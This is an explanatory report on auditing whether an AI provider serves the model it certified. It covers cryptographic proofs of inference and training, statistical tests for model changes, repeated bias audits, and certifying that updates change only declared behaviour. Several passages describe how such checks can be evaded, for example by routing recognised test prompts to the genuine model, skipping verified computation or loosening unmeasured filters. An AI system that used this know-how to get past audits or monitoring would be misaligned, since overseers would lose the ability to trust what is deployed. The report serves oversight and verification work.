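| Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens, on 32 CPU threads | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model, with the zkLLM system | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
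| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | One token after a prompt of 1,024, on one GPU | 58.8 seconds | *Maverick* |

The last row comes from FlashProve, an Anthropic system. Its model is less of an outlier than it looks because only about 16 billion of its parameters are active for each token.

Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That is too slow and expensive to do for every answer, but proving one answer in a thousand would add only about 5% to the computation. The auditor would have to choose the answers after the provider sent them, because otherwise the provider could use the certified model only when it expected to be checked.

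Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so they suit open models and trusted auditors. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short would still pass verification.

Song proposes leaving the ordinary floating-point server unchanged and proving only randomly chosen parts of its work, within a tolerance for rounding. In the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as much work to prove. With a lighter setting of 153 samples, the prototype took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

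Checks that need less computation give up some secrecy or coverage. One design in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values and 12.44 milliseconds to verify a path through them. But the provider reveals some weights with each proof, and a small change elsewhere in the model could go undetected. For open models, *Maverick* describes a check in which the server does no extra work. The client stores 3.3 GB of data to check a Llama 4 model whose weights take about 400 GB.

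### Proofs of training

A proof of training would show that the declared procedure and data produced the weights, without the trust in hardware that AICert requires. It is harder to generate than a proof of an answer because it must also cover how each update to the weights was calculated.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reviews earlier systems, including VeriLoRA, which proves a single step of fine-tuning an adapter for a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. At that speed, a short fine-tune of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove on one GPU. More recently, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for the operations it covers on a 512-token challenge, for models from 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes longer, roughly half an hour for the largest model.

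For the largest training runs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking random steps instead of proving every step. The developer would publish hashes of its data, initial weights and intermediate results, while an auditor's device recorded the traffic between the computers. When the auditor picked a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that the results matched. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training and that a working proof of concept is about 36 months away. Nobody has yet built or measured the complete system. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning after the main training, a common way for a provider to change a model between certification and restoration.

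### What a valid proof leaves out

Suppose the pharmacy chain now runs its assistant in an enclave that measures the weights and the system prompt. A father asks how much ibuprofen to give his three-year-old, and the assistant recommends an adult dose. The attestation is valid because the certified weights and prompt produced this answer, but the laboratory had never tested questions about children's doses.

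The chain's overdose filter runs in its app, which screens each question before encrypting it for the enclave. An engineer changes the filter's threshold so that it blocks almost nothing. Later attestations are still valid because the enclave never measured the filter. He then sets the app to send long questions to a cheaper model on another server. Those answers have no attestation, but a regulator will notice only if it asks for one with every answer.

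Moving the filter and the routing rules into the enclave would expose both of the engineer's changes, though the child's dose would still be wrong. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version of his system and suggests giving each its own commitment. For Fable 5, a proof that covered only the main model's weights would have left out the July classifier and the fallback model, Opus 4.8.

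## Testing from outside whether a model has changed

Enclaves and cryptographic proofs need the provider's help, and rerunning requests needs a copy of the weights. A customer or regulator with ordinary API access can still send prompts, keep the answers and compare them with later ones. For a restored model, this comparison works only if somebody collected answers before the model went offline or can run the original weights.

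A well-known early comparison is easy to misread. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. Facchini (2026) writes in *Auditing a Moving Target* that the three found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and that nobody had disclosed when or how the models changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) object in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the versions were explicitly different. Both descriptions can be true, because someone who used "GPT-4" throughout got different answers in June even though the snapshot had changed. But a comparison of two snapshots is not evidence that a fixed snapshot changes, and different answers are not necessarily worse.

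### Comparing two samples of answers

Suppose a regulator saved some of the pharmacy assistant's answers before it went offline and collects new ones after its return. Some will differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The regulator needs to know whether they differ more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. P is the distribution of answers from the reference model, and Q is the distribution from the API under test. The two hypotheses are

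H₀: P = Q on the test prompts

H₁: P ≠ Q on the test prompts

The reference answers can come from the same API at an earlier date or, for an open model, from a copy that the auditor runs. Both sets of answers need to be generated with the same settings, such as temperature.

The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. With M for the average number of matches, the distance between the two distributions is

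D = M(P,P) + M(Q,Q) − 2·M(P,Q)

The first two terms compare answers from the same version of the assistant, and the last compares answers from different versions. This example uses only the first word of each answer to keep the arithmetic simple. Asked about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, the old assistant begins with "Ask" (as in "Ask your pharmacist") 90% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time. The restored one begins with "Ask" 60% of the time and "Yes" 40%. Two old answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two restored ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a restored one with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the assistant had not changed, all three probabilities would be equal and the distance would be zero.

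A distance estimated from a limited sample is rarely exactly zero, even for an unchanged model. To test whether chance could explain the distance, the regulator can pool the old and new answers, split them at random into two groups and recompute the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.012. A regulator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would reject H₀.

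Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, or how often it detects a real change. They used 25 Wikipedia prompts in five languages, answers of 50 tokens, and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. When they compressed or watermarked five open models, the median power was 77.4% (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text). The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It detected fine-tuning in a Llama model more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts still came from Wikipedia. This helps auditors because they usually don't know what data a provider trained on.

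"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular hosts, against Meta's published Llama weights in summer 2024. Eleven gave different distributions of answers from those weights. The host Perplexity failed every test, and on the Wikipedia prompts its Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

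All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, a conflict of interest declared in the paper, but the code and data are public, so others can repeat the work. Together AI had disclosed that it compressed models. Either it didn't compress these models or the test was too weak to detect the compression, so a pass does not prove that the files are identical.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a variant for open models. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local copy, then ranks the API's answer among them by probability. If both run the same model, the ranks will be spread roughly evenly over many prompts. This method requires the model's weights but no old answers from the API.

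### Small changes and mixed traffic

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a provider could substitute a cheaper model without an auditor noticing, and found that several obvious checks failed. One check used programs trained to recognise a model by its style. This approach had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work, but it was only about 50% accurate, no better than chance, at telling a model from its 8-bit version. Benchmark scores also changed little. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 77.84% when compressed. Asking the model about itself revealed its family at best, and a system prompt could often make it claim to be a different model.

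Model equality testing also did badly on smaller models. Its power against 8-bit compression stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate of false alarms. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, since both groups used 25 Wikipedia prompts, 50-token answers and a temperature of 1. A later comparison by Chauvin and colleagues also found the test weak on models of up to 8 billion parameters. An auditor should therefore not assume 77.4% power for another model. With an open model, the auditor can make known changes and count how many the test detects.

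Detection is even harder if the provider sends only some requests to the other model. Cai and colleagues found that the test had worked on larger models, but its power there fell to about chance when 20% of the answers came from the compressed version.

This is because the distance depends on the square of the change in the share of answers. Suppose only a fifth of the pharmacy's customers reach the changed assistant. The share of answers that begin with "Yes" then rises from 10% to 16%, instead of to 40%. That change is a fifth as large, so the distance shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its former size, from 0.18 to 0.0072. An auditor would have had the same trouble with the fault that misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025.

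A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Keeping the prompts secret helps, but a before-and-after comparison usually repeats them, which gives the provider a second chance to recognise them. The auditor can draw fresh prompts from the same pool each time, but this makes the comparison noisier.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

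Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest token probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues use these for a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log-probabilities. After several requests, they average the value for each token and compare two periods:

S = the average, over all observed tokens, of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

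Suppose the probability of "The" falls from 50% to 40%, while that of "I" rises from 30% to 40%. The natural logarithm moves from −0.69 to −0.92 for "The" and from −1.20 to −0.92 for "I". The differences are 0.23 and 0.28, so S is about 0.26. Rounding makes the values fluctuate even for an unchanged model, so the auditor again shuffles the samples to see how large S would be by chance.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by lightly fine-tuning them, adding random noise or removing some weights. In the table below, accuracy is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test value than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

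| Method | Accuracy | Cost of one round of samples an hour for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability tracking with the prompt "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing with 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. A full comparison in these experiments used ten rounds from each period, so testing hourly takes several hours to detect a change. The confidence intervals for the first two accuracy scores overlap, so it is uncertain which is more accurate, though it is clear which is cheaper.

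Probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas model equality testing needed half to be removed. All three methods had trouble detecting fine-tuning done through a separate adapter. In the smallest model, one training step with an adapter changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. This gap in detection is significant because providers can fine-tune with adapters cheaply.

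Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Hourly tests with a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged endpoint, so they set a much stricter threshold, which included a rise of at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of these were on endpoints serving open-weight models, whose users might have expected the host to keep running the published files. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

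Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details. Nebius AI did say that it makes changes regularly, so at least some of the suspected changes were probably real.

The method depends on APIs that return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that answered through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the providers that offered none in March 2025. Access can also become more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

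### Prompts with two nearly equal answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature near zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, and a slight change to the weights won't alter it. But if two tokens are tied, the same change can make the model produce one of them every time.

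In their mathematical account of this effect, how easily a change can be detected depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the shift in the output probabilities and the noise comes from random sampling. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero for a prompt with one clearly most likely output, but if the top outputs are exactly tied, it grows without limit for almost every direction in which the weights could move.

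Prompts that a model answers inconsistently are easy to find. The auditor sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs tested. The auditor then samples each selected prompt repeatedly, once before the restoration to get a baseline and once after it. If a prompt used to give "Yes" and "No" about equally often, an unchanged model would give ten identical answers in a row only about once in 500 attempts.

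Chauvin and colleagues report that this method works about as well as probability tracking, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that use only text. They tested it on 131 endpoints for 78 models from 34 providers. It is probably the most practical option when an API doesn't return log-probabilities.

Rounding can also tip a near-tie, so this sensitivity could well cause a false alarm when a model is restored with the same weights on new chips. A perfectly repeatable server poses the opposite problem. It always gives the same token at a temperature of exactly zero, so the auditor would have to use a slightly higher temperature.

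Both of these cheap methods check only the first token of the output. A new system prompt will probably affect that token, since it comes before every request. A classifier that blocks questions about hacking probably won't react to the letter "x". Shortening answers by making the model more likely to stop could also leave the first token unchanged.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the equality test to assistants that act through software, comparing which tools they choose. The auditor gives the pharmacy assistant a fixed set of requests and records whether it opens the stock lookup or the drug-interaction database. Two samples match only if they came from the same request template and led to the same choice. Because there are so few possible outcomes, the test can detect any difference in how often the assistant picks each tool on those requests, given enough samples.

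### How many requests a rare change takes

An auditor who finds no difference in n random requests can still put a limit on how common an undetected change might be. Setting the chance of missing the change every time, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the affected share p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The pharmacy's laboratory asked 400 questions. If those were a random sample of customers' questions and none showed a difference, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the change affects no more than 0.75% of questions. With 50,000 questions a month, that would still allow 375 affected answers.

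Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard was planned to affect 0.03% of traffic. As calculated earlier, an auditor would need to send about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. But a single weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one, so the auditor would probably need to see several.

| Affected answers needed | Random requests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
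| 2 | 15,800 |
| 5 | 30,500 |
| 10 | 52,400 |

Sending 10,000 requests with 100 tokens of input and 200 of output costs about $27 at the GPT-4.1 prices used above. Judging the answers costs far more, especially if experts have to do it.

Chance differences are a worse problem. If the unchanged model disagrees with itself 1% of the time, comparing 10,000 pairs of answers would produce about 100 differences by chance, and the safeguard would add three. Detecting such a small increase reliably would take more than a million requests, even if the auditor knew the 1% rate exactly. The distance test would not help either, because a change to 0.03% of answers shrinks the distance by a factor of about 11 million.

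These calculations hold only if the auditor samples from traffic where the change would appear. Ten thousand prompts from Wikipedia might never trigger a safeguard on AI development. An auditor who suspects such a safeguard can instead ask only about that subject. If the safeguard affects one in ten of those questions, 30 questions are enough for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. This takes far fewer prompts, but it works only for changes the auditor already suspects.

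### Finding the cause and judging the importance

A detected difference could come from new weights, a new system prompt, a compiler update or a different type of chip. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish these causes, because any of them can affect users. One of the changes they detected, in a model hosted by Chutes, was probably superficial. The decoded tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, which suggests that the host had changed only how the tokenizer turns numbers into text.

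Auditors can narrow down the cause a little. If several unrelated models at one host change on the same day, new serving software is more likely than several new sets of weights. If the same snapshot changes at one host but not at another, the developer probably didn't retrain it. But to be sure, someone has to read the host's configuration log.

The size of a difference is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with the difference in accuracy on a coding test and found only a moderate correlation (R² of 0.39). Some pairs were far apart because the two models failed in different ways, with one writing incorrect code and the other producing nonsense. Conversely, the pharmacy's assistant could drop only its kidney warning, a small change in the text that would be dangerous for some customers. Detectors of this kind are useful for alerting an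 auditor to a change, but the auditor then has to repeat the tests that people rely on.

### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini did this with a bias audit published in November 2026. In each call, a model played a venture capitalist, read a short pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each study, the pitches stayed fixed while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names suggested two genders and six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious universities in the same three countries.

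Facchini's audit used 216 founder profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run. Facchini ran the audit on September 14, 2025, September 14, 2026, and October 18 and 19, 2026. The 46 runs total 248,400 calls over 13 months.

Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available in the same way a year later. Mistral and Google had retired theirs, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service that the audit used. The OpenAI model's name refers to a dated snapshot, and the prompts were identical down to the byte, yet the pattern of bias differed from the one in the first audit.

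| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name, compared with a White American one | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with a US one | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The numbers are differences between group averages, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The extra money for founders from elite universities fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and the advantage of a French name disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

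The evidence for each separate effect is much weaker. The audit used only 36 names, and quirks of a few names can look like differences between groups. When Facchini allowed for this and for testing nine effects at once, no single change remained significant. The individual tests use a bootstrap correction for the small number of names. The joint test does not seem to use the same correction, and without one, such tests tend to find too many differences. The October run offers some reassurance, because its results did not differ detectably from September's.

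The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed the serving software or replaced the model behind the name, and the answers cannot show which. The first audit did not record the model name returned with each answer, so attributing the 2025 answers to GPT-4.1 relies on the saved code. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on OpenAI's endpoints up to December 2025. If their endpoints included this snapshot, any change probably came later or was too subtle for a one-letter prompt to detect.

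### Successors with the same bias

Facchini also compared each of the four original models with its successor. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run on the language-learning pitch, but each successor's overall pattern of bias differed from its predecessor's.

DeepSeek's models changed the most. The old model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund elite founders than others, and the new one was 33 points more likely. The new model funded about 91% of elite founders, up from 62%, while the rate for the others barely moved, from about 56% to 57%. Among founders who got funding, the elite advantage in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

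Three of the four comparisons are between models tested a year apart, so the differences attributed to the new model could partly reflect other changes during that year. Only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day. The newer one showed a larger elite advantage, but the difference was no longer significant after the statistical correction.

In a third study, six models judged six pitches, from software for delivery firms to a physiotherapy app. The elite advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol.

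When the test was repeated after five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage had risen from 0.71 to 0.88, even though the model name in the request and the response was the same. This change did survive the correction. But there was only one repeat run, so nobody knows how much the model normally varies between runs. Part of the October run also finished much faster than the rest, so the serving conditions may have changed.

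### When audit evidence expires

Facchini uses these results to develop "evidence anchoring", a theory of how long an audit remains valid. This depends on whether a bias belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. If the whole class shares the bias and the provider controls the changes, the bias persists but the evidence about any one model goes out of date.

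The theory separates two ways this can happen. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but serves it differently. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model, perhaps while keeping its name. The return of Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 is an example of version drift. According to Facchini, Anthropic documents the change as a new safety filter with unchanged weights. That would fill one of the blanks in the restoration record above, but outsiders would still have no hash to compare.

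Facchini coded 43 passages from six companies' documents to see how much warning customers get. The stated notice periods for generally available models range from none to six months.

| Provider | Stated notice | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | A removal date only |
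| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or a set notice period before changing it. One person coded the passages with help from a language model, and nobody repeated the coding independently, but the published table lets readers check each passage.

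The theory fits these results, though Facchini developed it after seeing the data from the first two audits. It also covers only one of four possible cases, a bias common to many models that providers control. The advice to audit whole classes of models seems reasonable for finding the direction of a bias, but it is less useful for a fund that relies on one model, since gpt-5.6-sol showed no elite advantage on a pitch about saving energy in buildings.

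An audit can go out of date without customers noticing that the model has changed. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, but a fund that checked only the model's responses could have kept citing its September audit of gemini-3.7-flash after its requests were going to gemini-3.8-flash.

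## Certifying that an update changed only what was declared

The tests described so far check for any change, so model equality testing would reject any worthwhile update. An operator who updates a model on purpose already knows that it changed and needs evidence that the update changed only what was declared, especially where a law lets companies skip a new assessment for changes they declared in advance. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a statistical test for this and measures how often real updates would pass it.

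### Declaring a region before training

The method compares decisions, which are outputs that software can easily match, such as the option chosen in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the pharmacy assistant first sorts each question into "fine to take", "ask the pharmacist" or "do not take", and then writes its answer. The pharmacy chain wants to fine-tune the model so that it stops recommending adult doses for children.

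1. Before training, the chain describes the region of inputs where decisions may change, here questions about children's doses, and publishes a hash of the description. This region is the declared change envelope.
2. The chain trains the new model.
3. It runs the old and new models on the same customer questions, while customers still see only the old model's answers.
4. It counts the questions outside the region on which the two models decide differently. Their share of all the questions outside the region is the leakage.

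The test only compares two models' answers, so nobody has to mark them right or wrong. The hash stops the chain from redrawing the region after training, when a developer could draw it around exactly the decisions that changed and report no leakage. As with a configuration log, the hash is convincing only if someone outside the company stored it before training began.

A developer could also declare all traffic in advance, and leakage would again be zero. Usama and Qadir therefore require every certificate to state the envelope mass, m, the share of traffic inside the declared region.

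| Quantity | Meaning | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope mass, m | Share of all questions that fall inside the region | 800 of 10,000, or 8% |
| In-scope change | Share of the questions inside the region with a changed decision | 240 of 800, or 30% |
| Leakage | Share of the questions outside the region with a changed decision | 184 of 9,200, or 2% |
| Total change | Share of all questions with a changed decision | 424 of 10,000, or 4.24% |
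| Containment | Share of the changed decisions that fall inside the region | 240 of 424, or 57% |

The first four quantities are related by

total change = m × in-scope change + (1 − m) × leakage

For the pharmacy, 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.0424.

### Why a limit on total change fails

A cap on total change, though simpler than checking a declared region, can reject an update that changed only what was declared. In one experiment, Usama and Qadir trained a model to file science and technology news under business. The declared region, news classification, made up 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions in it. Those changes alone amount to a total change of 2.1% (0.089 × 0.237 = 0.021), so a 2% cap would reject the update even if nothing outside the region had changed.

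Raising the cap to 5% would let this update through with up to 3.2% leakage. But it would also admit an update that changed 5.5% of everything outside the news region and nothing inside it. For a medical update in the same study, the intended changes alone came to 4.1% of traffic, so the same cap would allow only about 1.1% leakage. A single cap therefore allows more leakage from small updates than from large ones, even if users outside the region care equally about both.

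### An audit that can stop at any time

Suppose the chain wants to certify that leakage is at most 5%, and accepts a 5% risk of certifying an update that leaks more. The formula used earlier for rare changes gives 0.95^59 = 0.0485, so the chain needs 59 random questions from outside the region with no changed decision. It has to fix that number in advance.

This calculation is valid for a single check of the data. In practice, operators watch the results come in and stop when the results look good, which gives a leaky update many chances to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at a 2% tolerance and recomputed a standard fixed-sample bound after every five samples. Repeated checking certified 33% of these updates, although a single check would have certified at most 5%.

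They use an anytime-valid test instead, which keeps its error rate however often the auditor looks. It works like a gambler's account. The auditor starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that leakage is 5%. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and an account built from fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The auditor can therefore check the account after every question and stop as soon as it reaches 20. After t questions with S changed decisions, the account holds

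M = B(1 + S, 1 + t − S) / (p^S × (1 − p)^(t − S))

Here p is the leakage rate the auditor is betting against. The denominator is the probability of the observed results at that rate. The numerator, which uses the beta function B, is their average probability over all rates from 0 to 1. If no decision has changed, S is 0 and the formula reduces to

M = 1 / ((t + 1) × (1 − p)^t)

| Questions without a change | Account at p = 0.05 |
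|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 59 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.67 |
| 157 | 19.89 |
| 158 | 20.81 |

The sequential audit therefore needs 158 questions, compared with 59 for the fixed one. After 158 questions, bets against leakage rates above 5% would have earned even more, so the result rules those rates out too. At a 2% tolerance the same formula gives 451 questions, which matches the figure Usama and Qadir report.

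The account shrinks at first because the auditor spreads the stake over every possible leakage rate, and the bets on high rates lose when no changes appear. A second version of the test puts half the stake on zero leakage and the rest on rates below the tolerance. It needs at most 72 questions, but it certifies only a tolerance fixed in advance, while the first version can certify any tolerance the data support. Usama and Qadir had left the tolerance out of their hashed descriptions, so they applied this second test at a much stricter error level. Other developers can avoid the stricter level by hashing the tolerance together with the region.

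If one decision changes, the audit can continue, but the first version then needs 210 questions instead of 158. The questions must be a random sample of traffic that the developer didn't use to train or choose the new model. If the developer audits several candidates and releases the best, it must divide the 5% risk among them.

### Allowing for numerical noise

Some decisions will change even if the update is perfect. Usama and Qadir measured this self-disagreement floor by running each old model again with a different batch size. This changed 0.71% of decisions for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 0.95% for a Llama model with 8 billion. Across all six models they tested, the floor was between 0.4% and 1.2%. At the Qwen model's rate, a set of 158 questions would include at least one such change about two-thirds of the time, so most real audits will need more than 158.

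No certificate can go below this floor, but the noise is concentrated in questions on which the model's two leading options are nearly tied. Excluding these questions, which made up 3.5% of the total for the Qwen model, lowered its floor to 0.04%. An auditor can therefore report leakage on the remaining questions separately, since a change there is much more likely to come from the update.

The repeatable serving described earlier would remove this noise, but newer measurements show larger slowdowns. *Detent* (2026) found that deterministic mode multiplied the time per output token by 1.59 to 6.34 in SGLang and by 2.83 to 10.3 in vLLM, two popular serving programs. *CoRun* (2026) reports that such methods can cut a server's token output by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism slowed every other request in its batch and cut output by 56%. An operator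 could still use a deterministic server for the audit alone, but the results would then describe a server that customers don't use.

*Detent* offers a faster method. It keeps the quick routines but fixes in advance which ones the server uses, so the choice no longer depends on how busy the server is. The results are repeatable only while these settings stay the same, so the settings belong in the configuration log.

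### How far ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir collected 34,136 questions from eleven areas, nearly all multiple-choice or classification tasks. They trained models to improve on medical questions, improve on legal questions, or follow the new rule for filing news. Only about 7 to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. The news update moved 83% of science and technology articles to business, as intended, but about 90% of the decisions it changed had nothing to do with classifying news.

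The news update leaked so much partly because "Science/Technology" was always option D and "Business" was always option C in the training data, so the model partly learned to prefer C to D on any subject. Shuffling the options during training reduced the Qwen model's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, which is still about eleven times the floor.

The other undeclared changes barely showed in accuracy scores. After the medical update, the Qwen model changed 9.9% of its decisions outside medicine, but its accuracy there rose by only 1.1 points because most of the changes cancelled out. Ten fine-tuned models published by other developers also differed from their originals on 6 to 14% of decisions, while their overall accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points.

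A language model that judged whether each question belonged to the update's declared subject did about as well as chance at predicting which decisions outside the declared region would change (leakage). A short trial run of the training did much better in seven of eight cases. But a developer who used such a forecast to draw a region with only 5% leakage outside it would have had to declare 19 to 40% of all traffic, which is too much for a narrow update.

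Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, was the best predictor of the amount of leakage. Across 256 trained versions, the rank correlation between leakage and average KL divergence outside the region was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is partly because a decision can change only where the divergence is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the old model's two leading option probabilities. If the old model favours "ask the pharmacist" over "fine to take" by 60% to 40%, the decision can switch only if the divergence is at least 0.02. At 95% to 5%, the divergence must be at least 0.405.

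The correlation is not very surprising, because both measures describe how much the same option probabilities moved. It is useful because developers can calculate the divergence from older traffic before the audit. A bound calculated this way predicted less than 10% leakage for 99 of the trained versions, and 93 of those leaked less than 5%.

### Anchoring the new model to the old one

Anchoring adds a penalty during training whenever the new model departs from the old one on ordinary traffic:

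training loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL divergence on the anchor questions

The anchor questions don't need an answer key, because the old model's probabilities serve as the target. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. The table gives results with β = 1 for updates trained through an adapter. The effect is the percentage-point gain in accuracy for the medical and legal updates, and the percentage-point increase in articles filed under business for the news update.

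| Model and update | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, anchored | Effect, ordinary | Effect, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | +8.1 | +6.9 |
| Qwen, news | 21.8% | 1.6% | +82.7 | +84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | +8.8 | +11.7 |
| Llama, news | 30.5% | 2.7% | +83.1 | +83.9 |

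None of the ordinary versions could be certified at 5% leakage. An anchored version of each update was certified after 200 to 1,750 questions, with β raised to 10 where necessary. Other remedies worked less well. A lower learning rate still left at least 12.1% leakage for the Qwen news update. Penalising changes on the training questions themselves could reduce leakage enough, but a penalty that strong also erased almost all of the news update.

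Anchoring reduces some of the smaller gains. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, the ordinary Qwen update improved accuracy by 2.8 points and the anchored updates improved it by 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring also suppresses improvements outside the region, since the test counts every change there as leakage, good or bad.

Anchoring does not always work. When Usama and Qadir retrained all the weights at their highest learning rate, anchored models still leaked 12 to 20%. Cutting the rate to a tenth brought leakage below 3%. Whatever they tried, a Mistral model failed to get a certificate in most audits. In contrast, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems changed at most 2% of multiple-choice decisions outside mathematics in the main Qwen and Llama models, without anchoring.

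The anchor and audit questions came from the same pool, which favours anchoring. When the researchers anchored on some subjects and audited on others, seven of eight versions still passed with β = 10. But all the questions had the same format, and the format seems to matter, since anchoring on general chat text hardly reduced leakage.

An update that does very little can also earn a certificate easily. Twelve of thirteen further anchored models passed on questions the researchers had held out, but for three of the twelve, the intended medical improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

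### Small subjects, longer answers and open-ended chat

Leakage is an average, so it can be low even when an update has greatly changed the model's behaviour on a small subject. In one experiment, Usama and Qadir taught the Qwen model 400 false facts with anchoring. Overall leakage was only 5.3%, but the model changed its decision on 89% of questions about similar facts that should have stayed the same. The pharmacy should therefore test high-risk subjects, such as overdoses, separately and divide the 5% risk among those tests.

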